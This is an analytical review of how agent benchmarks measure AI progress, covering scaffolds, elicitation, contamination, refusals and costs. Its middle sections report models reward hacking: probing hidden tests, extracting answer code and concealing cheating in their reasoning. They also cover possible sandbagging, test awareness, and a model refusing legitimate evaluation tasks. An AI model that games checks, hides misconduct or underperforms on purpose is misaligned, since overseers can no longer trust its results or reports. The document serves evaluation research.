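In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of agents on scientific problems, the scaffold mattered more than the model. Moving the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy scaffold to DSH raised its score by 11.0 points out of 100, with an interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Changing the model while keeping the same scaffold changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points. Fewer timeouts explain part of HY4's gain, but 8.6 points remained after the researchers excluded runs that timed out.

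*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. Before collecting the data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap.

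There are three reasons to treat the 28-point gap as an upper estimate. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the scaffolds differed in more than loop design. Finally, chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds, even if all three were equally good.

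Small samples make this last problem worse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, with one run per task. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. The same scaffold came last for all three models tested, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen, so some of the scaffold effect may be real.

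Scaffolds often affect token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found up to a 40-fold difference in token use, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. Liu and Han found that Claude Code began every model call with 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Over 50 turns, that adds up to 830,000 tokens for Claude Code and 40,000 for mini-SWE-agent. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, as in AISI's cyber tests, Claude Code would use about a third of its budget on this repeated text. Two agents with the same token budget can therefore have very different numbers of tokens left for the task itself.

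### How much of the variation belongs to the scaffold

Public leaderboards contain far more combinations of model and scaffold than any single experiment. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used two leaderboards to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified, all 166 entries | 53% | 38% | 9% |
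| SWE-Bench-Verified, 35 overlapping entries | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 entries | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a model has one entry and its scaffold has no others, we can't separate their effects on the score. The second row includes only models with at least two scaffolds and scaffolds with at least two models. That leaves ten models and ten scaffolds, so the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench figures are more precise, with an interval of 4% to 14% for the scaffold's share.

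These shares understate how much the scaffold matters when comparing successive releases. The SWE-Bench-Verified entries span almost three years, with scores from 0.4% to 79.2%, so the differences between models are very large. Successive releases are much closer together, but the differences between scaffolds don't shrink in proportion.

Bulut's Terminal-Bench estimates put the variance in log-odds at 0.22 for scaffolds and 0.10 for model-scaffold pairings. The same model's ability therefore typically differs by √(2 × (0.22 + 0.10)) = 0.8 between two randomly chosen scaffolds, which is enough to raise a 50% chance of solving a task to 69%. The true effect is probably a little smaller, because some of the pairing variance is ordinary variation between runs. Although scaffolds account for only 8% of the variance, their effect can be as large as the gain from a new release.

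The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) was designed to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine tests, at a cost of about $40,000. A specialised scaffold did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on one test and 11 of 12 on another. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

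Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger version of the HAL data and asked how well its rankings would hold up under other conditions. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = *σ*²(M) / (*σ*²(M) + *σ*²(MT)/*n*(T) + *σ*²(MS)/*n*(S) + *σ*²(e)/(*n*(T)*n*(S)))

Here *σ*²(M) is the variance between models, *σ*²(MT) is how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task, *σ*²(MS) is how much it varies from scaffold to scaffold, and *σ*²(e) is the remaining noise. *n*(T) and *n*(S) are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking, and 0 means pure noise.

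Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except the one for scaffolds. If *σ*²(M) and *σ*²(MS) are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. On the nine HAL tests, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

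Hardy and colleagues found no clear sign that scores varied more across models than across scaffolds overall, whereas Bulut found that they varied far more across models. The types of scaffold probably explain part of the disagreement. The coding scaffolds on Bulut's two leaderboards do broadly similar jobs, while HAL includes general-purpose scaffolds alongside ones designed for a single test. HAL also has only two or three scaffolds per test, which makes any estimate of their effect rough.

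### When the scaffold reverses a ranking

CORE-Bench, one of the HAL tests, asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the original code and data. HAL ran every model in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that the comparison would be fair. In December 2025, its developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* how four models did in both CORE-Agent and Claude Code:

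| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both ran in CORE-Agent, but about 36 points higher when both ran in Claude Code. (These figures don't include later corrections to the grading.) An evaluator who tested the models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that the new one was worse.

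The developers weren't sure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 did just as well in a plain ReAct loop as in Claude Code, which makes the second explanation more likely. The main problem may therefore have been that CORE-Agent no longer suited the newest model.

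### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

Evaluators have to choose between giving every model the same scaffold and finding the best scaffold for each. A shared scaffold keeps differences in tools and prompts from being mistaken for differences between models. It also lets other researchers reproduce the result and keeps the evaluator from favoring one model by putting more work into its scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for these reasons.

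This appears to work when models differ widely. Bulut estimated models' abilities on Terminal-Bench without using any results from Terminus 2, the test's reference scaffold. For the 25 models that had also been run in Terminus 2, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with their Terminus 2 results. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight tests in which changing the scaffold changed the scores but left the agents' ranking fairly stable.

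Choosing the highest-scoring scaffold for each model also inflates scores by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries a new model in five equally good scaffolds, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high. If the older model ran in only one scaffold, its score won't have this upward bias. Evaluators can avoid the bias by choosing the scaffold on a separate set of tasks, but they still need to give each model a similar number of tries.

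A shared scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. CORE-Agent was the same for every model, yet its results for Opus 4.5 were badly misleading. Evaluators build shared scaffolds with the models they have at the time, which may put the next release at a disadvantage. Developers may also train models in their own scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another.

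The case for using the best scaffold is strongest in safety testing, because attackers will use whatever scaffold works. An evaluator who tests a model in a poor scaffold may declare it safe when it isn't. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a comparable set-up doesn't guarantee full elicitation.

Evaluators rarely put equal effort into scaffolding each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. If that tuning had lengthened those two models' time horizons by half, the gain would have looked like progress between models.

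The best solution is to test each model with both a shared scaffold and the best available one. The shared scaffold is better for measuring how much a release adds, and the best available scaffold is better for estimating what the model can do. If both rank the models in the same order, the ranking is fairly safe. If they disagree, as with the two Opus models, the evaluator can rank the combinations of model and scaffold but not the models themselves. Evaluators who can't run both in full can run the shared scaffold on every task and check it against the developer's own tool on a small sample. On CORE-Bench, even a small sample would probably have revealed the 36-point gap between scaffolds for Opus 4.5.

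### Making elicitation systematic

Elicitation can easily become an open-ended search for a higher score. METR (2024) proposed a set of guidelines to prevent this, based on two separate sets of tasks. Evaluators improve the agent on development tasks and then measure it on test tasks. They sort failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions.
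- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

On the development tasks, evaluators fix every spurious failure and then work on the other failures. They can stop after addressing all the major causes, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. On the test tasks, they may still fix spurious failures and any other types they chose in advance, but they count the rest as failures. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that they overfitted the agent to the development set.

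Finally, the evaluators say they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described this whole procedure as informed guesswork because it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way. It still tunes its agents on a separate development set.

When comparing releases, evaluators also have to apply the same rules for repairing spurious failures to each model. If they rerun only the new model's spurious failures, they create an apparent gain unrelated to ability.

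AISI introduced its own checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in July 2025. It asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They must also keep test material out of the data they use for tuning. The checklist covers prompts, tools and fixing obvious failures, and researchers also report unsuccessful attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI notes that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a difference in elicitation effort could easily be mistaken for a better model.

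Evaluators can find many of these problems by reading transcripts of agents' runs. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI examined 6,390 runs of nine models on hacking tasks. Kapoor and colleagues found that on three of the HAL tests, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in about 40% of failed tasks. Those obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but evaluators can start by checking the runs where they occurred.

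Even careful elicitation can miss an ability. *The Elicitation Game* tested this on models that researchers had deliberately built with hidden skills. Prompting recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered them on a programming task. Failing to bring out a skill with prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it. The result doesn't show how much evaluators usually miss, because ordinary models aren't built this way.

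Readers can judge the elicitation only if evaluators publish details such as the model and scaffold versions, prompts, tools and reasoning settings. Evaluators should also state how many set-ups they tried for each model and how much staff time they spent. Naming the scaffold isn't enough. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one.

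Starace's study is a good example of open reporting. It followed a preregistered plan and listed its departures from that plan, including switching reasoning off because of its cost. That departure makes the scores a poor guide to what the models can do with reasoning on.

### Re-testing old models

Scaffolds improve over time, so a trend that pairs each model with the scaffold of its day combines two kinds of progress. Suppose an old model has a 60-minute horizon in its original scaffold. Eighteen months later, a new model has a 12-hour horizon in a new scaffold. The evaluator then reruns the old model in the new scaffold:

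| Old model's horizon used for the comparison | Growth over 18 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, in its original scaffold | 12-fold | 5.0 months |
| 90 minutes, if the new scaffold helps it | 8-fold | 6.0 months |
| 48 minutes, if the new scaffold suits it badly | 15-fold | 4.6 months |

The first row shows how quickly the best available agents improved, and the second shows how much of that improvement came from the model. The third exaggerates the model's progress because it uses the lower of the old model's two results. To compare what the models can do, evaluators should use the higher one.

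Recent improvements in coding scaffolds don't seem to have inflated the trend much. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, the number of the 45 hard tasks it solved changed by at most one. They also cite a study that ran a fixed model in 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold and found no significant gain in score, although token use nearly doubled.

Over longer periods, re-testing could make the trend steeper or flatter. Many older models had small context windows, and Lewis's results suggest that better handling of old messages could help them a lot. That would raise the early points and flatten the trend. But GPT-4o's horizon fell when METR moved it to Inspect, and Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so newer software doesn't always help an older model.

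Evaluators can no longer re-test every old model, but each time they change scaffolds, they can practically run several models in both the old and new ones, as METR did with five. These should include old and new models, because METR's scores rose for some models and fell for others, so no single correction would have suited them all.

Models with downloadable weights are especially useful for re-testing old models because evaluators can keep their own copies. A model that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers had replaced a model's weights while keeping the same name, so a re-test through such a provider may not test the old model.

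## Scores that mislead: cheating, memorised answers, refusals and faulty tasks

Even when every model gets the same scaffold and budget, a comparison between releases relies on the evaluator's record of which runs succeeded. That record can be wrong. An agent can get credit for a task it didn't do, or fail a task within its ability because it refused, a tool broke or the instructions were unclear.

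Suppose an agent would honestly solve a task in a share *p* of its runs. If the evaluator records a share *f* of those runs as failures and a share *c* of the other runs as successes, the measured success rate is

*q* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

If *f* and *c* are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is (1 − *f* − *c*) times the true difference, so errors that affect all models equally make progress look slightly slower. Unequal errors can distort the comparison much more. In the table, the old model's true success rate is 40% and the new model's is 50%. Both error rates are 5% except where the first column gives another figure.

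| Errors | Old model | New model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both models | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| New model cheats more (*c* = 15%) | 41% | 55% | 14 points |
| Old model refuses more (*f* = 20%) | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| New model refuses more (*f* = 20%) | 41% | 42.5% | 1.5 points |

Cheating by new models and refusals by old ones therefore make a trend too steep, while refusals by new models make it too flat.

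### How agents cheat

In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Researchers also call this reward hacking. In the calendar task, an agent might find the hidden unit tests and write code that returns the expected date for each one, without repairing the fault. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

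Many well-known tests leave room for cheating. Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026* reports that BenchJack, a tool from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, found 219 flaws in ten popular agent tests. An agent that exploited such flaws scored 100% on SWE-Bench-Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, and most of its runs never called a language model. This shows how easy cheating would be but not how common it is, and the Berkeley group doesn't accuse the leading models of cheating this way.

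In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked in its cyber tests attempted to cheat. It tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which used shortcuts, workarounds and explicitly prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and mentions models that searched the internet for solutions. Some of these attempts may have failed and so produced no false success, but a six-point difference in cheating rates could still distort a comparison between two models if nobody reviews the runs.

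Evaluators can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI also found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), however, says that monitoring written reasoning is likely to work, because the most advanced models rely on such reasoning for hard tasks. Both could be right, because a model may need little reasoning to look up an answer, even when solving the task would take a lot. Reviewers therefore need to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

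### One model with three time horizons

METR's reviewers examine each suspicious run and normally count confirmed cheating as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also published what the 50% horizon would be under two other rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
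| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. METR's suite has few long tasks, and excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative ones.

Suppose an agent makes 60 runs on long tasks, with 18 honest successes, 24 honest failures and 18 runs in which it cheated. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 43% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. Without cheating, the agent might have solved anything from none to all of those 18 tasks, so its true rate lies between 30% and 60%. Leaving the runs out gives the right answer only if the agent would have solved those tasks as often as the others. That is unlikely if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, as METR's progress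 report suggests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to.

METR's standard rule is therefore probably the closest to the truth, provided reviewers catch nearly all the cheating. It puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the rule may understate the ability of models that cheat a lot, because it gives them no credit for tasks they cheated on and could have solved honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

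The choice of rule also changes the apparent gain between releases. Smith, writing for gentic.news, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4 if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The horizon therefore doubled from GPT-5.4 to Sol under the standard rule but grew more than 20-fold under the lenient one.

Cheating affects other models' results too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent's recorded success rate at some task length is 50%, and 16% of those successes are illegitimate, its true rate is 42%. With a typical slope of *b* = 0.6, an evaluator who didn't check the runs for cheating would overestimate the agent's horizon by about 45%, which is about ten weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling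 time. That error would matter little when measuring progress over eighteen months, but it is almost as large as the 50% gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's revised suite.

### Answers seen in training

An agent can follow the rules and still get a misleading score if its training data included the task or its solution. Researchers call this contamination. It tends to favor newer models, because their training data include more of what people have posted about older tests. It can make progress on public tasks look faster than it is, even if reviewers find no cheating in the transcripts.

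Contamination is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40% when METR's public tasks are excluded, but this may only mean that the model is good at those tasks. A gap between public and private tasks is good evidence of contamination only if the two groups would otherwise be equally hard for the model.

A company can also train for a test without seeing the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of every task in HCAST, the main source of METR's longer tasks, are public. According to the post, METR had only six tasks that took two to four hours, most of them hacking contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none. It suggests this may be because AI companies were cautious about dangerous cyber skills in early 2025. A company could have lengthened its next model's horizon by training it on hacking contests. The model would have gained a real skill, but readers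 would have mistaken it for broad progress in software work.

This argument shows that METR's measure was open to targeted training, but not that any company took advantage of it. The larger January 2026 suite should make such training harder. Nobody seems to have measured how much contamination or targeted training has contributed to the growth in METR's or AISI's horizons. Private tasks protect against contamination but only partly against targeted training, because a company can guess what kinds of tasks they include.

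### Failures that hide an ability

The transcript study by the UK AI Security Institute found many runs in which the agent failed because it never really attempted the task. The study covered nine models released by two anonymous developers between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

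The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then measured the length of all the transcripts and counted messages and tool calls. Finally, they searched for telltale phrases and used another language model, GPT-4.1, to check messages from selected runs for statements such as requests for more information. The table lists the main problems. A higher number in a model's name means a newer model from the same developer.

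| Models | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| B1, B2 and B3 | Fewer than 75% of the model's messages included a tool call |
| B4 | About 30% of runs consisted almost entirely of refusals |
| B5 | 10% of runs contained a standard refusal, and 31% contained a usage-policy warning |
| A3 and A4 | The models rarely used reasoning tokens, although AISI had set reasoning to "high" |

B4 called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, often to submit a refusal. B1, B2 and B3 more often gave up partway. In the runs that GPT-4.1 checked, 20% to 60% of their messages said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

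Repeating a task reduces the effect of random refusals on whether an agent solves it at least once. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task and refuses at random in 30% of its runs, its chance of at least one success in ten runs falls only from 99% to 96%. But more runs don't help if the agent refuses particular tasks every time. AISI looked at B4's failed attempts on ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 barely used the main tools for running code. Its refusals therefore probably reduced the number of tasks it was measured as able to solve, as well as how reliably it solved them.

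AISI couldn't tell how many more tasks the models would have solved without these problems. The effect on the trend is also uncertain. Developer B's older models tended to give up, which lowers the early points and makes the trend steeper, but its newer ones tended to refuse outright, which lowers the later points and makes it flatter.

AISI paid about £300 to have a language model apply ten checks to the transcripts of 90 failed runs. At that rate, applying the same checks to all 6,390 runs would have cost about £21,000. Keyword searches are much cheaper and were enough to reveal B4's refusals.

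Evaluators can prevent some refusals by testing models without their usual safeguards. As a trusted testing partner, the UK AI Security Institute can disable developers' filters, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores from such tests are better evidence of a model's capabilities, but they overstate what ordinary users will get from it.

Ambiguous instructions can lead an agent to solve a different problem from the one the scoring program checks, and so fail despite having the ability. An agent may also use a method that the task doesn't clearly forbid, and reviewers may treat a legitimate success as cheating. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often agents cheat. Rewording a task between two releases can therefore change the measured gain, even if the new wording is better.

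### Models that recognise a test

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's February progress report considered whether capable models hold back, and described monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Even good elicitation might not overcome sandbagging, since prompts failed to recover the hidden programming skills in *The Elicitation Game*.

A model that recognises it is being tested has more opportunity to underperform selectively. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Such awareness could raise a score if the model uses it to exploit the scoring program, or lower the score if the model hides an ability. METR worried mainly that future models might learn to conceal misbehaviour, and it did not estimate how awareness affected Sol's horizon.

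Nobody seems to have measured how much a frontier model's capability score changes because the model recognises the test. For now, the possibility of such an effect is a reason to look for sandbagging, but not a basis for adjusting the trend.

### Whether larger budgets make the errors worse

A longer run gives an agent more chances to cheat. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly but has a 1% chance of cheating successfully with each million tokens. It will appear to solve the task in 2.5% of runs at AISI's low cap of 2.5 million tokens, and in 39% of runs at 50 million. Its capability curve will rise steadily even though it can't do the task. The effect is smaller on tasks within the agent's reach, because many runs will end in an honest success before the agent cheats.

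METR found that at least 16% of successes on long tasks were illegitimate. Larger token budgets may lead to more cheating, but long tasks are also harder, so agents may cheat on them because they are stuck. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would need to compare different budgets on the same tasks.

Larger budgets can also correct false failures, since an agent has more time to work around a broken tool or correct a misreading of the instructions. They help much less when the agent has stopped trying. B4 repeated its refusals for hundreds of messages. In AISI's sample of unsolved tasks, three other models wrote longer messages as the run went on, and they tended to call fewer tools when their messages were longer. The newest models showed almost no sign of giving up in AISI's checks, which may partly explain why newer models gain more from large budgets.

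Nobody seems to have measured how cheating or refusal rates change with the budget when other conditions are equal. Evaluators could measure this for cheating using runs they already have. They would record how many tokens the agent had used when each cheat first earned credit, then draw the capability curve twice, counting those runs first as successes and then as failures. If the gap between the curves widened at larger budgets, cheating would account for part of the apparent gain from the extra budget. AISI's finding that cyber horizons grow about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million would be a good one to check this way.

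### When people judge the work

An agent can pass every hidden test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. A fix to a calendar program might give the right dates, but its code could be so tangled that the program's maintainers would reject it. METR found that agents performed substantially worse under holistic scoring, which considers the overall quality of the work, than under automatic scoring.

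If people accepted the same share of passing work from every model, the horizons would be shorter but the trend would change little. The share might fall, however, if companies train new models mainly on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training has brought gains in programming and mathematics, but is harder to use when success is unclear or slow to check, as in deciding what to research next. If the share did fall, automatic scores would exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the level of ability.

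There is some evidence of such a gap. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original suite. METR's tasks were also easier, so the scoring method may explain only part of the difference. Naam adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, METR-style trends will increasingly overstate progress on such work. But the comparison covers only four months at one company, and it uses extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones. It also conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that agents improved at similar rates on tidy and messy tasks.

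Models are improving on some work that requires judgement, but the rate is unknown. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two results are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being useful in practice. A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

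METR separates verifiable tasks from other work when it assesses a new release. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a single test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. It still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. In its progress report on earlier models, METR described a similar split, with strong results in recreating programs and finding software vulnerabilities but weaker ones in strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.

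To compare releases on work of this second kind, evaluators need people to grade the old and new models' output together, without knowing which model produced it. Otherwise the graders' standards may rise as models improve, and the scores will then understate the progress.

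## Whether progress comes from better models or from more spending

Even if every score were accurate, part of a rising trend could come from evaluators spending more on each task. METR has given some newer models larger token budgets than older ones, so this could affect its trend as well as AISI's.

There is no single correct way to divide progress between better models and more spending, because newer models gain more from the same extra tokens. In the earlier illustration based on AISI's cyber horizons, an evaluator who moved to newer models and also raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would see the horizon grow about 41-fold in a year. Giving the larger budget to the older models lengthens their horizon 2.4-fold, so the budget accounts for about a quarter of the total doublings. Giving it to the newer models lengthens theirs sevenfold, so it accounts for about half.

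An easier question is whether agents have become more expensive relative to the work they do. If they haven't, the same kind of progress can continue without AI labour becoming unaffordable.

### Total cost, hourly cost and the cost ratio

The total cost of a task is the cost of the agent's run. The hourly cost is that total divided by the time a human expert would need, and the cost ratio is the total divided by what the human would charge. In the table, an older model has a horizon of one hour, a newer one has a horizon of eight, and human experts earn $120 an hour. The last two columns show two possible prices for the newer model's work.

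| | Older model | Newer model, cheap | Newer model, expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a task at the horizon | $4 | $32 | $320 |
| Hourly cost | $4 | $4 | $40 |
| Cost ratio | 3% | 3% | 33% |

The total cost rises in both cases. In the cheap case, it rises only because the newer model does a bigger job. Redwood Research argues that we shouldn't credit such a gain to extra spending, since the next model could repeat it at the same cost ratio. In the expensive case, some of the gain may have come from spending closer to what human labour would cost, which can happen only a limited number of times before hiring a person is cheaper.

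A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested a simple check, which is to compare the doubling time of costs with that of horizons. If total cost doubles every *d*₁ months and the horizon every *d*₂ months, then after *T* months

hourly cost = initial hourly cost × 2^(*T*/*d*₁ − *T*/*d*₂)

If horizons double every 4.3 months, hourly cost stays constant when total cost doubles at the same rate. If total cost doubles every 3 months instead, hourly cost doubles about every 10 months. An agent that starts at 3% of human cost would then cost as much as a person after a little over four years.

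### Ord's case for rising hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord worried that progress was coming from more spending. By his figures, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size over seven years, and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Researchers had also found large efficiencies, but he thought it plausible that costs had still risen exponentially.

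Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that total spending would be misleading. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it runs agents until performance levels off. Sometimes it spends just enough to reach that point, and sometimes many times more. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's GPT-5 evaluation that plots the time horizon against the money allowed per task.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the cheapest such line that touched its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. The slope of the curve at any budget *x* is

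*e* = (*x*/*h*) × (d*h*/d*x*)

where *h* is the horizon at that budget. At the sweet spot *e* is 1, so a 1% larger budget buys a 1% longer horizon. (Ord describes this as the point where diminishing returns set in. Strictly speaking, each extra dollar starts to buy less somewhat earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average return per dollar peaks.)

Ord also marked a saturation point, where *e* has fallen to 0.1 and a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Doubling the budget there lengthens the horizon by 7% and raises the hourly cost by 87%. Ord acknowledges that the 0.1 threshold is arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to the horizon METR reports for a model.

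The table gives some of his readings:

| | At a lower budget | Near the highest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour, on 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, on 1.5-hour tasks |

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the same chart. On tasks at its full horizon, o3 therefore cost almost three times as much as a person and failed half the time.

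Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that unsustainable spending partly drives METR's trend and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind it.

Ord listed several weaknesses in his own analysis. He had curves for only a few models, and he compared costs with horizons rather than with release dates. He also didn't calculate a trend line or a correlation. Some models didn't submit answers until the budget had nearly run out, which distorted their curves. The most serious problem was that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, an unusually expensive model. Ord thought their true costs might be several times lower. If o3's true cost was a fifth of the charted cost, its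 rate at full horizon would be $70 an hour, well below the human rate.

### What the solved tasks cost

A detailed reply to Ord appeared on Redwood Research's blog in 2026. Its author used METR's public records of individual runs, which cover more models and newer ones than Ord's chart. They multiplied each run's token count by the model's listed price, then divided by the human cost of the same task.

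For each model, the author took the tasks the model had solved that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. The typical cost ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. Among solved tasks, longer ones had lower cost ratios, probably because agents solve mainly the cheaper long tasks.

The author then asked how fast horizons would grow if companies refused to spend more than a fixed share of the human cost. The affordable horizon is the longest task length *t* at which

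P(solved at *t*) × P(cost within the cap, if solved at *t*) ≥ 0.5

If an agent solves 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, it solves 54% of the tasks for less than the cap, so two hours is still within its affordable horizon. For models released since 2024, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months in every setting tested, from no cap to a cap of 1/32 of the human cost. The tightest cap excluded some models but barely slowed the trend.

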